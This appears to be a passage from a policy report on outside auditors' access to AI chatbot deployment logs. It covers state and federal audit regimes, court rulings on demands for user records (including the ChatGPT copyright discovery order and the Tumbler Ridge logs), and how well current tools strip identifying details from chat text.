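The developer must give the auditor everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, according to Wilson Sonsini. Whether that includes users' conversations will probably depend on what the developer has promised in its framework. Suppose it has promised that a classifier will screen all conversations for help with biological weapons and that staff will review every serious flag within a day. To confirm this, an auditor would need the times of the flags and reviews, the reviewers' notes and at least some of the flagged conversations, plus a sample of unflagged ones to see what the classifier missed.

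The developer might answer that the times and notes are enough. The auditor would then have to dispute this, probably in private, with the company that is paying her. She would have little basis for requesting conversations about sleeping pills unless the developer had chosen to cover self-harm in its framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* describes the act as covering catastrophic risk, including risk from a developer's internal use of its models. The auditor may therefore find it easier to justify a request for internal logs than for consumer logs, and internal logs raise fewer privacy problems.

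The auditor must follow the developer's security protocols and confidentiality requirements, according to DLA Piper (2026). Requiring secrecy is sensible, but letting the audited company write the rules is risky, because a broad clause could discourage an auditor from taking evidence of lawbreaking to the state. HIPAA has an exception for contractors who have such evidence. DLA Piper also notes that no Illinois state body has an explicit right to see an unredacted audit report. The developer must publish a version of the report and keep the full one for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but state officials may never read the passages the developer blacks out. In a Medicare audit, by contrast, the agency commissions the review and receives the findings.

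### The White House Accord and the FTC's orders

The newest federal instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on September 29, 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed it. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

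The companies each agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

On this schedule, the auditor arrives a month before the standards are due. If she helps write them, she will later be judging her own work. The schedule also doesn't cover records, so access to deployment logs will depend on contracts that the companies are presumably negotiating now. An auditor who wants to draw her own sample of conversations would be wise to have that right written into the contract before signing, since she can't appeal to a statute afterwards.

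Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, order companies to answer questions for a study of their industry. The FTC doesn't need the companies' agreement or a suspicion that they broke the law. In September 2025 it sent orders to seven companies that offer companion-style chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test and monitor the chatbots' effects on children and teenagers, how they process what users type, and how they use or share personal information from conversations.

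Federal law limits what the FTC may publish about a company's trade secrets, so such a study normally ends in a report with combined or anonymous findings. The study can also take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. An AI developer may replace its main model several times in that period.

### How much an auditor can vouch for

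Two auditors with the same legal rights can check very different amounts. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers of an audit know how much confidence it deserves. The levels differ in how much the auditor has to rely on the company's word.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. At that level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the organization. AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further, and at AAL-4 the auditor could rule out deception serious enough to change the result. Brundage and colleagues consider both levels infeasible for now. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

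Under the proposal, auditors would have access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews, in proportion to the level of assurance (AAL). Deployment logs matter most from AAL-2 upward. Suppose a developer claims that its classifier catches 95% of conversations about self-harm. An auditor at AAL-1 might test the classifier on her own prompts and review the developer's figures. At AAL-2 she might draw a sample of real conversations and have specialists judge what the classifier missed. At AAL-4 she would also have to verify that nobody had removed unfavorable conversations before she drew the sample.

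Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change their models and users change their behavior. They suggest combining periodic deep reviews with automated monitoring and new reviews after major releases or incidents. An annual audit of the kind Illinois requires could describe a model that the developer has already withdrawn. Logs would help because an auditor can read past conversations even if the model that produced them is no longer running.

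### Transcripts that developers have shared voluntarily

Some developers have let outsiders read transcripts, but the best-known cases involve tests rather than ordinary use. In August 2025, OpenAI gave METR the hidden reasoning that GPT-5 had produced in METR's evaluations. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's report before publication. The transcripts that Anthropic and AISI prepared for METR a year later came from security tests.

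These reviews show that outsiders can find important things in transcripts, and that developers can share them without obvious serious harm. A company can also search its own transcripts better when it expects an outsider to read them, as Anthropic did when it found its fourth incident. But the reviews didn't involve anyone's private chats, so a developer's willingness to share test transcripts is weak evidence that it would share consumer logs, which contain far more personal information and may be more embarrassing.

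### The argument over a legal right

Supporters of a legal right to access point to the influence developers have when access is voluntary. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially shape the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their non-public information. A developer can invite auditors when things are going well, leave out a troubled product, or hire a different auditor next year. Readers also can't compare results across companies, because each contract allows different access. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement and disclosure of financial relationships. These measures would reduce the problems but wouldn't help when a developer refuses to be audited.

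A legal duty to disclose conversations to auditors might suit some developers. A company that volunteers its users' conversations risks a privacy lawsuit like those OpenAI already faces over other disclosures. If a statute required the disclosure, the company would have a much better defense, and under the GDPR a legal obligation is a ground for sharing personal data without consent. The statute would also place the same burden on its competitors.

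Negotiated access has been faster than access required by law, however. METR was due to receive Anthropic's files within weeks of the first disclosure, while Illinois audits won't begin until 2028 and the EU has already postponed its logging rules by more than a year. A contract can also cover problems that legislators didn't foresee. The summaries that an AI agent writes for itself during long tasks were central to the AISI investigation, but few people drafting the AI Act in 2023 would have thought to give them to auditors.

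Developers have three main reasons to resist a legal right of access, the first of which is security. Logs can contain working attack code and prompts that defeated a safeguard, and every extra copy gives hackers another target. This is a good argument against handing over copies, but a weaker one against access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, and secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments, could allow analysis without transferring the logs.

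Trade secrets are a second concern, especially for hidden reasoning, which a competitor could use to train its own model. But Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. Under the DSA, a company that objects must propose another form of access, which is a reasonable compromise.

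The objection about user trust is harder to answer. People tell chatbots things they haven't told their families, and some would stop if they knew an official might read what they wrote. Posner had the same worry about hospital patients. A person who dislikes one developer's voluntary audits can switch to a rival, but a legal right would apply to every large developer, so switching between them wouldn't help.

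OpenAI cannot easily push this argument far, because its own contractors already read real conversations. If that is compatible with users' trust, access by a smaller number of auditors bound by professional secrecy should be too. But in Tran and colleagues' survey, consent and the removal of identifying details were the two safeguards that made sharing more acceptable. A legal right of access overrides consent, so whether users accept it may depend heavily on the removal of identifying details.

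## How courts have treated demands for user records

A law that opened deployment logs to outsiders would eventually end up in court. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches and seizures by the government, and judges have used it to stop two cities from collecting businesses' customer records on demand. Private litigants have had more success. In a copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, which is the closest thing so far to a full-scale test of outside access.

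### Hotel registers in Los Angeles

Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, car, dates of stay, room and method of payment, and to keep the records for 90 days. Any police officer could ask to see them. An operator who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. A group of motel owners sued in 2003, and in 2015 the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4.

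In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), Sotomayor wrote for the majority that a business must have the chance to have a neutral decision maker review an official's demand before facing a penalty for refusing it. Lawyers call this precompliance review. Under the Los Angeles rule, police could have searched a motel ten times a day for three months, found nothing, and still arrested the owner for refusing the next search.

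Cities can meet this requirement with little effort. An officer can issue an administrative subpoena, usually a simple form, without evidence that the hotel has broken any rule. If the owner objects, an administrative law judge can settle the matter, though Sotomayor expected few objections. The ruling left in place the duty to keep a register, which the motel owners hadn't challenged.

In his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), Justice Antonin Scalia argued that motels keep honest registers because they never know when an officer might inspect them. He said an owner working with drug dealers could demand judicial review just to gain time to make false entries. The majority replied that police could get a warrant without telling the owner, or guard the register until a judge had ruled. Scalia called the idea of guarding it "equal parts 1984 and Alice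 in Wonderland."

Scalia's worry is more serious for deployment logs, since an engineer can change a database more easily than a clerk can rewrite a paper register. But the majority's remedy is also easier to apply, because nobody has to guard the logs in person. A statute could require the developer to preserve the requested logs as soon as the request arrives, and let it contest afterwards whether to hand them over.

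### Every Airbnb booking, every month

In 2018, New York City passed an ordinance to help it find illegal short-term rentals. It required Airbnb, HomeAway and similar platforms to report every short-term rental in the city each month, including the address, the host's name and contact details, the number of nights, the fees, and the account that received the rent. The platforms sued, and on January 3, 2019, a month before the ordinance was due to take effect, a federal judge blocked it while the case continued.

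Engelmayer (2019), in *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.*, found two points in the city's favor. No officer would enter the two platforms' offices, and the ordinance listed the data precisely, so officials couldn't choose what to take. But he called the scale "breathtaking." Every month, with no end date, the city would receive what amounted to a "wholesale replica" of each platform's records on New York users. In 2016, that would have covered more than 700,000 Airbnb bookings, whether or not anyone suspected the hosts. The ordinance gave the platforms no forum for contesting a month's demand before penalties applied. The city had also sent them only 15 targeted subpoenas, which made it hard to argue that ordinary methods had failed.

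Engelmayer said that, by the city's reasoning, a city could make every medical provider hand over all its patient records each month in case some revealed billing fraud. A Medicare audit, by contrast, starts with a small sample of claims.

The city had also argued that the data was about the hosts, so the platforms had no privacy of their own to defend. Engelmayer disagreed, reasoning that platforms have commercial reasons to keep their users' details confidential, because competitors could exploit the information and users might leave. He relied on the appeals court's opinion in Patel, which had described guest records as the hotel's private property. Data Protection Report's *Companies' right to privacy* (2019) emphasizes that the ruling rested on the companies' privacy rights, not their users'.

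So ownership matters somewhat here, but it helps the custodian. A New Hampshire-style clause making users the owners of the information in their chats probably wouldn't take this objection away from developers, because they would still possess the logs and have the same commercial reasons to keep them confidential.

Users would have more trouble raising the objection themselves. Engelmayer quotes the Supreme Court's general rule that people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a third party. In 2018 the Court declined to apply that rule to phone location records. Chat logs can be at least as revealing, so Maria might have an argument, but the developer's argument is better established for now.

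### What a regulator could still demand

If a state ordered every chatbot developer to send it a copy of all residents' conversations each month, the order would probably fail under Engelmayer's reasoning, even if officials promised to look only for safety problems. His ruling was preliminary and based on a limited record, but a demand for millions of private conversations seems no easier to justify than a demand for a list of apartment rentals.

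Suppose a regulator asks one developer for 10,000 random conversations about medicines from the previous month. It explains that it is checking the developer's published error rate, and allows 30 days to comply or object before an administrative judge. This looks much more like a valid subpoena, which must be limited in scope, relevant to its purpose and specific about the records sought. The developer could still point out that nearly all the 10,000 users had done nothing wrong. But the regulator would be investigating the developer, and the Patel majority didn't require officers to suspect even the business whose records they wanted to see.

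A legislature could therefore give a regulator a permanent power to copy logs, as long as each use of the power had its own limits and the developer could contest it before paying a fine. These safeguards would slow the regulator down. Airbnb had received ten subpoenas from the city and objected to many of them, and the city usually had to go to court, negotiate, or both.

Some industries have less protection because anyone who enters them knows that inspectors will come. The Supreme Court has recognized only four of these "closely regulated" industries, which Engelmayer lists as mining, firearms, liquor and junkyards. The majority in Patel refused to add hotels, partly because running one poses no comparable risk to the public. Supporters of AI regulation could say that frontier models do pose such a risk, but the Court has also looked at how long the government has regulated a business,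 and California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. In *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, Little reads Patel as narrowing the exception for these industries, which makes the exception a poor foundation for an audit law.

None of this matters when the developer consents by signing a contract with an auditor. Audits under Illinois's law are only partly voluntary, because the developer picks the auditor but the state requires the developer to open its files. If a developer objected to a particular request, it might argue that the state was forcing it to submit to a search by a private firm. No one has tested that argument on the Illinois law, whose first audits are more than a year away.

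### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

Private parties in a lawsuit can demand records through discovery, the stage before trial when each side must give the other relevant evidence. The copyright litigation against OpenAI combines 16 lawsuits in federal court in Manhattan, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). The plaintiffs include The New York Times, other news organizations and many authors.

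In May 2024 the news organizations asked for ChatGPT logs related to their articles, to find out whether the chatbot was reproducing the articles. OpenAI answered that it couldn't readily search for these logs. It compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. To find every mention of The New York Times, it would have had to decompress billions of conversations. The two sides agreed to use a sample, then spent months arguing about its size and who could read it.

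| Date | Proposal or order | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | News organizations propose a sample | More than 1.4 billion |
| June 2025 | OpenAI makes a counteroffer | Up to 20 million |
| July 2025 | News organizations ask the court to order a larger sample | 120 million |
| August 2025 | News organizations, having accepted the smaller size, choose the sample | Nearly 20 million |
| October 2025 | OpenAI offers only conversations related to the plaintiffs' works | About 200 to 1,200, on the plaintiffs' own estimate |
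| November 2025 | Magistrate judge orders the whole sample | 20 million |

The news organizations selected the conversations from a list of dates and similar details that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then began to retrieve the conversations and remove names, contact details and identifying numbers. An auditor should also want to select the sample from such a list, because a developer that chooses the sample can leave out its worst weeks.

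In October 2025 the news organizations asked for the entire sample. OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the matching conversations. The news organizations said OpenAI had gone back on an agreement, while OpenAI said the parties had never settled which conversations it would produce.

OpenAI proposed to find the relevant conversations with agreed search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that also appear in the plaintiffs' works. For the rest, it would use classifiers to report what kinds of things people were using ChatGPT for, without revealing what they had typed. The news organizations had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations would bear on their works, so OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant to the claim that ChatGPT's answers infringed their copyright.

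On November 7, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. OpenAI had not explained how production would put its users' privacy at risk, given the protections already in the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). Wang refused to reconsider in early December, and then ordered OpenAI to give the same sample to the authors in the class action.

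Wang considered the other 99.99% relevant to OpenAI's fair use defense. Fair use is an exception in copyright law that depends partly on whether a new use harms the market for the original. To judge this, the plaintiffs would need to see what ChatGPT produces in general, including when nobody mentions a newspaper. Similarly, an auditor needs ordinary conversations to find out how common a harm is.

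OpenAI's classifiers could have supplied totals, but the plaintiffs would have had to trust the labels. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes that an offer to run the search and report the results can shift control to the party holding the data. The other side may then be unable to check that the results are complete or test a different theory. In the copyright case, the search terms would also have had to anticipate every way ChatGPT might paraphrase an article.

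### The three safeguards

OpenAI appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who upheld the orders on January 5, 2026. He accepted that Wang had protected users through three safeguards: the small size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting what the parties may do with the evidence. The sample was at most about one in a thousand of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI had kept.

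OpenAI argued that Wang should have chosen its proposal because it intruded less on users. Stein found no authority that required Wang to order the least burdensome form of discovery, or to explain why she rejected OpenAI's proposal.

A district judge overturns a magistrate's order of this kind only if it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law, and Stein wrote that Wang's rulings were neither, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. A different magistrate might have accepted OpenAI's search and also been upheld. In *Nichols v. Noom* (2021), another magistrate in the same court ordered the company behind a weight-loss app to find relevant chats with search terms, because she was concerned about exposing users' food anxieties and other personal troubles. Wang distinguished that case, reasoning that every conversation in the ChatGPT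 sample was relevant.

The ruling therefore helps an auditor who wants a broad sample, but it doesn't establish that courts will always prefer one. Similar safeguards weren't enough in the Chicago abortion records case. The news organizations had a clearer need for the evidence, because they could connect the whole sample to a defense OpenAI had raised.

### The users who weren't in court

None of the people who wrote the 20 million conversations took part in the dispute. OpenAI (2025) argued on their behalf in its December objection, though it also had its own reasons to keep the logs from its opponents. It pointed out that its tool removed names but was not designed to remove private facts that don't identify anyone, such as medical details or a secret trading strategy.

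It also accused the court of a double standard. When OpenAI asked for The New York Times's logs of its staff's use of OpenAI's models, the newspaper cited reporters' privilege, and Wang refused to compel it to produce them. The court had thus protected the privacy of a party with lawyers, but not that of millions of people who didn't know anyone wanted their chats. The comparison is imperfect because reporters' privilege is a legal protection specific to journalists' work, but it does show the advantage of having someone in court to claim a protection.

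OpenAI relied most heavily on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), an insider trading case involving thousands of wiretapped phone calls. A federal appeals court held that the trial judge should have limited disclosure to the relevant calls, and that a protective order wasn't enough to protect the innocent people who had been recorded. Stein distinguished the case because investigators had recorded those calls secretly and perhaps illegally. ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily submitted their communications," as National Law Review quotes him, and nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep them.

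That distinction works for Maria but not for her brother Tom, who submitted nothing. His position is closer to that of someone whose friend's phone the government has tapped. Stein's reasoning does not cover people in Tom's position, but an audit law would have to, since a random sample of conversations will include many of them.

### The dispute after the order

The dispute over what OpenAI had to produce continued after the order. By January 6, the news organizations were calling for sanctions and wanted OpenAI to retrieve possibly millions of deleted chats, according to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026).

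In July 2026 the plaintiffs filed a sanctions motion, mainly alleging that OpenAI had redacted the sample so heavily that they couldn't use it, deleted billions of outputs, and not disclosed a separate set of about 78 million de-identified chats. These are one side's accusations, and the parties had already given opposite accounts of whether OpenAI ever agreed to hand over the full sample.

Each allegation describes something that could go wrong in an audit, whether or not it happened here. A custodian that redacts its own records can remove too much, out of caution or to hide something, and the recipient cannot see what was removed. An auditor would need a way to challenge a redaction, perhaps by having a third person compare a few redacted conversations with the originals. Deletion is a problem even under court supervision. In this case, Wang had ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve ChatGPT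 logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

The alleged third set of chats matters because a party can't request records it doesn't know about. The news organizations accepted 20 million conversations after OpenAI described how much work it took to retrieve and de-identify them. If OpenAI already had a larger de-identified set available, they negotiated without knowing an important fact. An audit law could require the developer to list its log collections for the auditor, including any prepared for its own research, before she chooses a sample.

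### The Tumbler Ridge conversations

People investigating a single disaster need one person's conversations in full, rather than the broad sample the copyright plaintiffs wanted. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and she had opened another. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California for negligence.

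OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the court to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3, 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She held that they had not shown compelling reasons for secrecy that outweighed the tradition of public access to court records. She considered a "blanket" request especially inappropriate because the press had already published many of the conversations.

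Corley allowed only the narrow redactions the plaintiffs had requested, which cover material such as tactical advice and guidance on making explosives or other weapons. She gave the parties 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for keeping conversations containing that material under seal, and set the release of the rest for December 8.

The plaintiffs also wanted to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, but Corley refused. A central issue in the lawsuits is how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems, and the redactions would have hidden some of the conduct that the court has to judge. The same conflict between privacy and review will arise in audits of self-harm safeguards, because the most private sentence in a conversation may be the one that the classifier should have flagged.

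OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the continuing police investigation. Corley was unpersuaded, partly because the police hadn't asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. She also noted that no person or body in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in the month or more since the parties filed their motions. That reasoning makes sense for a case so widely known in the province, but it would be unfair to apply it to a random sample, because users can't object to a disclosure they don't know about.

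Corley ordered publication, which an auditor would rarely need. An auditor could read the logs in confidence and publish her findings, so the objections to her access should be weaker than those to unsealing. But the standard that helped the plaintiffs applies to documents in a court file. An auditor who asked OpenAI for the same conversations before anyone had sued could not have relied on the tradition of public access.

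### Does the Stored Communications Act cover chatbots?

Corley's order also addresses the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that could obstruct audits. Congress passed it in 1986 to protect messages and records held by communication and remote computing services. These services generally may not disclose a user's communications, and they may not give user records to a government body without the user's consent or the required legal process. The Massachusetts court interpreted this law in *Ajemian v. Yahoo*, the case about a dead user's emails.

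Lawyers could argue either way about whether a chatbot developer is like an email provider. Both store people's private messages, but an email provider delivers those messages to another person, while a chatbot user writes to the developer's own system, which replies.

OpenAI argued in the Tumbler Ridge cases that the Act was a reason to keep the logs sealed. Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. That finding leaves open whether the Act does apply, so another developer could try to show that it does with better arguments or evidence. Other judges are also free to disagree with a district court.

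If the Act did cover chatbots, a state law that simply ordered developers to give conversations to a regulator might conflict with it, and the federal law would prevail. A developer could also cite the Act to turn away a private auditor. The Airbnb case suggests that requiring user consent could avoid the problem. New York's ordinance required platforms to get hosts' consent to the disclosures, and let them do so by announcing that continued use counted as consent. Engelmayer declined to find that the Act would probably defeat the ordinance, because the platforms' own privacy policies already warned hosts that officials might receive their data.

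A state could copy that provision for chatbots. Users would consent only by accepting the terms of service, and that kind of consent is weak for children and for people like Tom. Congress could settle the matter more cleanly by adding an exception for audits to the Act.

### What an audit law would have to supply

The news organizations could demand logs because they had a claim against OpenAI. An auditor who suspects that a chatbot gives bad advice about medicines hasn't suffered an injury, so she can't sue to find out. She also can't rely on litigants to look on her behalf. The experts in the copyright case are examining fair use, and if they came across a dangerous answer about sleeping pills, the protective order would probably stop them from passing it on.

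The lawsuit also let Wang decide what the plaintiffs could see by comparing each request with the claims and defenses in the case. An audit has no such limits unless a statute or a published audit plan sets them.

Someone would also have to settle disputes over access, as Wang did. In Illinois, the auditor and the developer may disagree about which materials are "reasonably necessary," and the firms that have analyzed the law describe no quick way to get a neutral decision. Precompliance review, usually seen as a protection for the business, would also help the auditor. If the developer refused a request, she could ask an administrative judge to decide instead of choosing between a weaker audit and a quarrel with her client.

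The news organizations also had strong reasons to challenge OpenAI. They rejected its search proposal, pressed for the full sample and then complained about what they received. An auditor paid by the developer has less reason to persist and may not have the money for experts or a long dispute. A regulator could partly address this by choosing the auditor, as Medicare does, or by paying for a second expert when the first accepts a developer's refusal too easily.

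In litigation, a judge can punish a party that leaks protected evidence or destroys records, which is why the plaintiffs could take their allegations to the judge in July. In an audit, the contract's confidentiality clause binds the auditor, but a developer that deletes or over-redacts logs may face only criticism in a report, so an audit law would need penalties for both sides.

Stein's ruling came about 20 months after the first request for ChatGPT logs, even with a judge, a protective order and well-funded opponents. A dispute that long would outlast an annual audit. Much of the time went on questions a regulator could answer once for every developer, such as how large a sample may be, who selects it and what the developer must remove from it. Neither the New York nor the California court gave users a representative, but users could have one when a regulator writes those rules.

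## Whether identities can be removed from conversations

The court in the copyright case let the plaintiffs read 20 million ChatGPT conversations partly because OpenAI would first de-identify them, which means removing or altering details so that a record no longer identifies a person. Users in Tran and colleagues' survey also found sharing more acceptable on that condition. American hospitals have long had legal standards for de-identification, but those standards suit some parts of a deployment log much better than others.

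### The two HIPAA standards

The HIPAA Privacy Rule no longer restricts what a hospital does with a record once the hospital has de-identified it. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* describes two ways to de-identify a record under 45 CFR 164.514(b).

The Safe Harbor method requires a hospital to delete 18 kinds of identifier, whether they belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members. These identifiers include names, telephone numbers, email addresses, record numbers, IP addresses, full-face photographs, every part of a date except the year, and places smaller than a state. The hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The last kind is any other unique number, characteristic or code. Even after deleting all of these, the hospital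 does not meet the method's requirements if it actually knows that the remaining details could identify someone, for example because they include the patient's past role as president of the state university.

Under the Expert Determination method, a person with statistical expertise must find a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results. HHS does not define "very small" as a number, and it acknowledges that some risk remains under either method. Some experts put an expiry date on their findings because computers improve and new data sources appear.

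### Sweeney and the governor's hospital record

The worry about re-identification, which means working out whom a de-identified record is about, goes back to Latanya Sweeney. As a graduate student in the 1990s, she bought the voter roll of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and used it to pick out the hospital record of the state's governor, William Weld, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Latanya Sweeney Fights for Data Privacy One State at a Time*. The hospital data had no names, but both it and the voter roll gave dates of birth, genders and ZIP codes.

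In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) estimated from census data that date of birth, gender and five-digit ZIP code together probably singled out 87% of the US population, or 216 million of 248 million people. These figures come from a passage quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records.

Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, argues that the case was unusual because Weld was so prominent, but agrees that it profoundly affected HIPAA. The Safe Harbor list blocks this match. HHS cites estimates that the combination of full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for over half of US residents, while that of year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for about 0.04%.

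Sweeney's later work is more relevant to chat logs because it identified patients through events rather than birthdays, and people tell chatbots about many events. *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* compared newspaper stories about hospital visits with "anonymized" hospital records that Washington State shared or sold, and found the matching record 43% of the time. Sweeney told Health Data Management, in *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, that any unique combination of details that appears in both a named and an unnamed dataset is enough to link the records.

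### Why tables are easier than text

In a table of medical records, every column has a label, so a programmer can delete the surnames of a million patients at once. An expert can then count how many rows share the same age, sex and ZIP code. If a row is unique, the expert can blank out a value, replace an exact age with "under 30", or shift the age by a year or two, until each row matches at least one other.

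In a deployment log, the account data, time and model version are stored in separate fields, as in a table, while the prompts, outputs, hidden reasoning and review notes are free text. The Safe Harbor list of identifiers applies equally to both, but in free text someone has to find the identifiers first, and some phrases are ambiguous. HHS gives the example of "5/97" in a doctor's note, which could be a date or a ratio. It also says that a hospital may leave in "Newark, NJ" on its own if nobody can tell what the phrase refers to. Free text is a bigger problem for the expert's method, because almost every long conversation is unique and counting matching records therefore gives the expert no useful measure of the risk that someone could be identified.

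### How a tool cleans a chat log

Suppose Maria's message reads in full: "My brother Tom Alvarez, 34, has been taking sleeping pills with whisky since the fire station let him go in March. Is that dangerous? Which clinic near Concord could see him this week? His cell is 603-555-0142."

A de-identification tool first detects identifiers. Fixed rules can catch a phone number by its format. A small model trained on labeled text can mark "Tom Alvarez" as a name, and a larger language model can read the whole passage and list whatever looks identifying. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, combined all three in a free tool called DeidSharp. It runs on one workstation, so no text has to leave the hospital. DeidSharp can remove everything that any detector flags, and if a detector fails, it returns nothing instead of a partly cleaned note.

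Next, the tool masks or replaces what it has found, and either it or a person makes other details more general.

| Detail | Mask | Realistic substitute | More general version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Alvarez | [NAME 1] | Dan Moreno | The user's brother |
| 603-555-0142 | [PHONE] | Another number | None needed |
| Concord | [PLACE] | Another town | New Hampshire |
| 34 | Safe Harbor allows it | 36 | In his thirties |
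| The fire station let him go in March | Only "March", probably | Another month | He recently lost his job |

Replacing identifiers with invented substitutes, rather than blanking them out, makes the text easier to read and makes a real name that the tool missed hard to spot. The substitutes need to be consistent, or a reader can't tell that Monday's chat and Thursday's chat mention the same person. *TIDE 2.0*, a 2026 paper on a tool for clinical notes, found few open tools that produce substitutes both realistic and consistent across a patient's notes. It also warns that blanking out every detected passage removes medical content along with the identifier.

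Finally, a person or another model reviews the result, but neither is reliable. When Burkin had the language model check its own findings, it rejected about a quarter of the real identifiers. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, had three trained people mark the identifiers in 100 notes from a children's cancer service. Language models then removed 414 details that the people hadn't marked. An expert checked 49 of these, and all were real identifiers.

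### What the tools miss

Researchers mainly report a tool's recall, the share of real identifiers it finds, and its precision, the share of its removals that were identifiers. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues measured both in *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), using texts that included doctors' referral letters. The studies count differently, so the figures below are comparable only within a study.

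| Study and texts | Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkin, nursing notes | DeidSharp, set to catch the most | 98.9% | About 54% |
| Burkin, nursing notes | DeidSharp, set to spare ordinary text | 96.5% | 83% |
| Palacios and colleagues, children's cancer notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 88% |
| Palacios and colleagues, children's cancer notes | OpenMed PII, a purpose-built tool | 80% | 69% |
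| Aghakasiri and colleagues, referral letters | Llama 3.3 | 99% | 75% |
| Aghakasiri and colleagues, referral letters | Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool | 76% | 17% |

Language models do better than most of the older tools, but their results vary with the text. DeidSharp's recall was 98.9% on nursing notes but 95.3% on discharge summaries. *SHIELD* (2026), a test on 1,381 varied clinical notes, reports average recall of about 90% for the best language models, but no model found more than 66% of the locations.

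In Palacios and colleagues' test, 29% of the identifiers Claude missed were details that only locals would recognize, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital or the name of a hospital building. Adding those categories to the instructions recovered 48 of these 61 identifiers. A hospital can write such instructions because it knows its own buildings, but a chatbot developer would need to know the nicknames of every school, factory and bar its users mention.

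There is less evidence on chats themselves. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) examined tutoring transcripts that a company had already de-identified with a Presidio-based system. The system had missed 159 names and removed a lot of arithmetic. Over 90% of the "phone numbers" and "driver's licenses" it flagged were false positives.

### From percentages to people

If 5% of the 20 million conversations in the copyright case contained one identifying detail each, which is an assumed figure and not a measured one, one million conversations would need cleaning. A tool with 99% recall would miss the detail in 10,000 of them, leaving conversations that still expose someone.

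The true number could easily be higher, because many conversations contain several identifying details and missing one is enough to expose the conversation. If each of the million conversations has five details, and the tool has a separate 1% chance of missing each one, about 4.9% of the conversations, or 49,000, will keep at least one.

This is why an auditor should ask for error rates per conversation, which few studies report. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) report a comparable rate for bc2, their own tool for removing names and signs of race from police reports before California prosecutors decide on charges. After redaction, 3.3% of narratives still contained at least one detail that the law required the tool to remove. At that rate, 33,000 of the million conversations would stay exposed. Prosecutors' offices had flagged incomplete redaction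 in only 0.7% of the reports they processed. The samples differ, but people who use a tool every day may well overlook some of its mistakes.

| Assumption about the million conversations | Still exposed |
|---|---|
| One detail each, 99% caught | 10,000 |
| One detail each, 96% caught | 40,000 |
| Five details each, 99% caught | About 49,000 |
| Same failure rate per document as bc2 | 33,000 |

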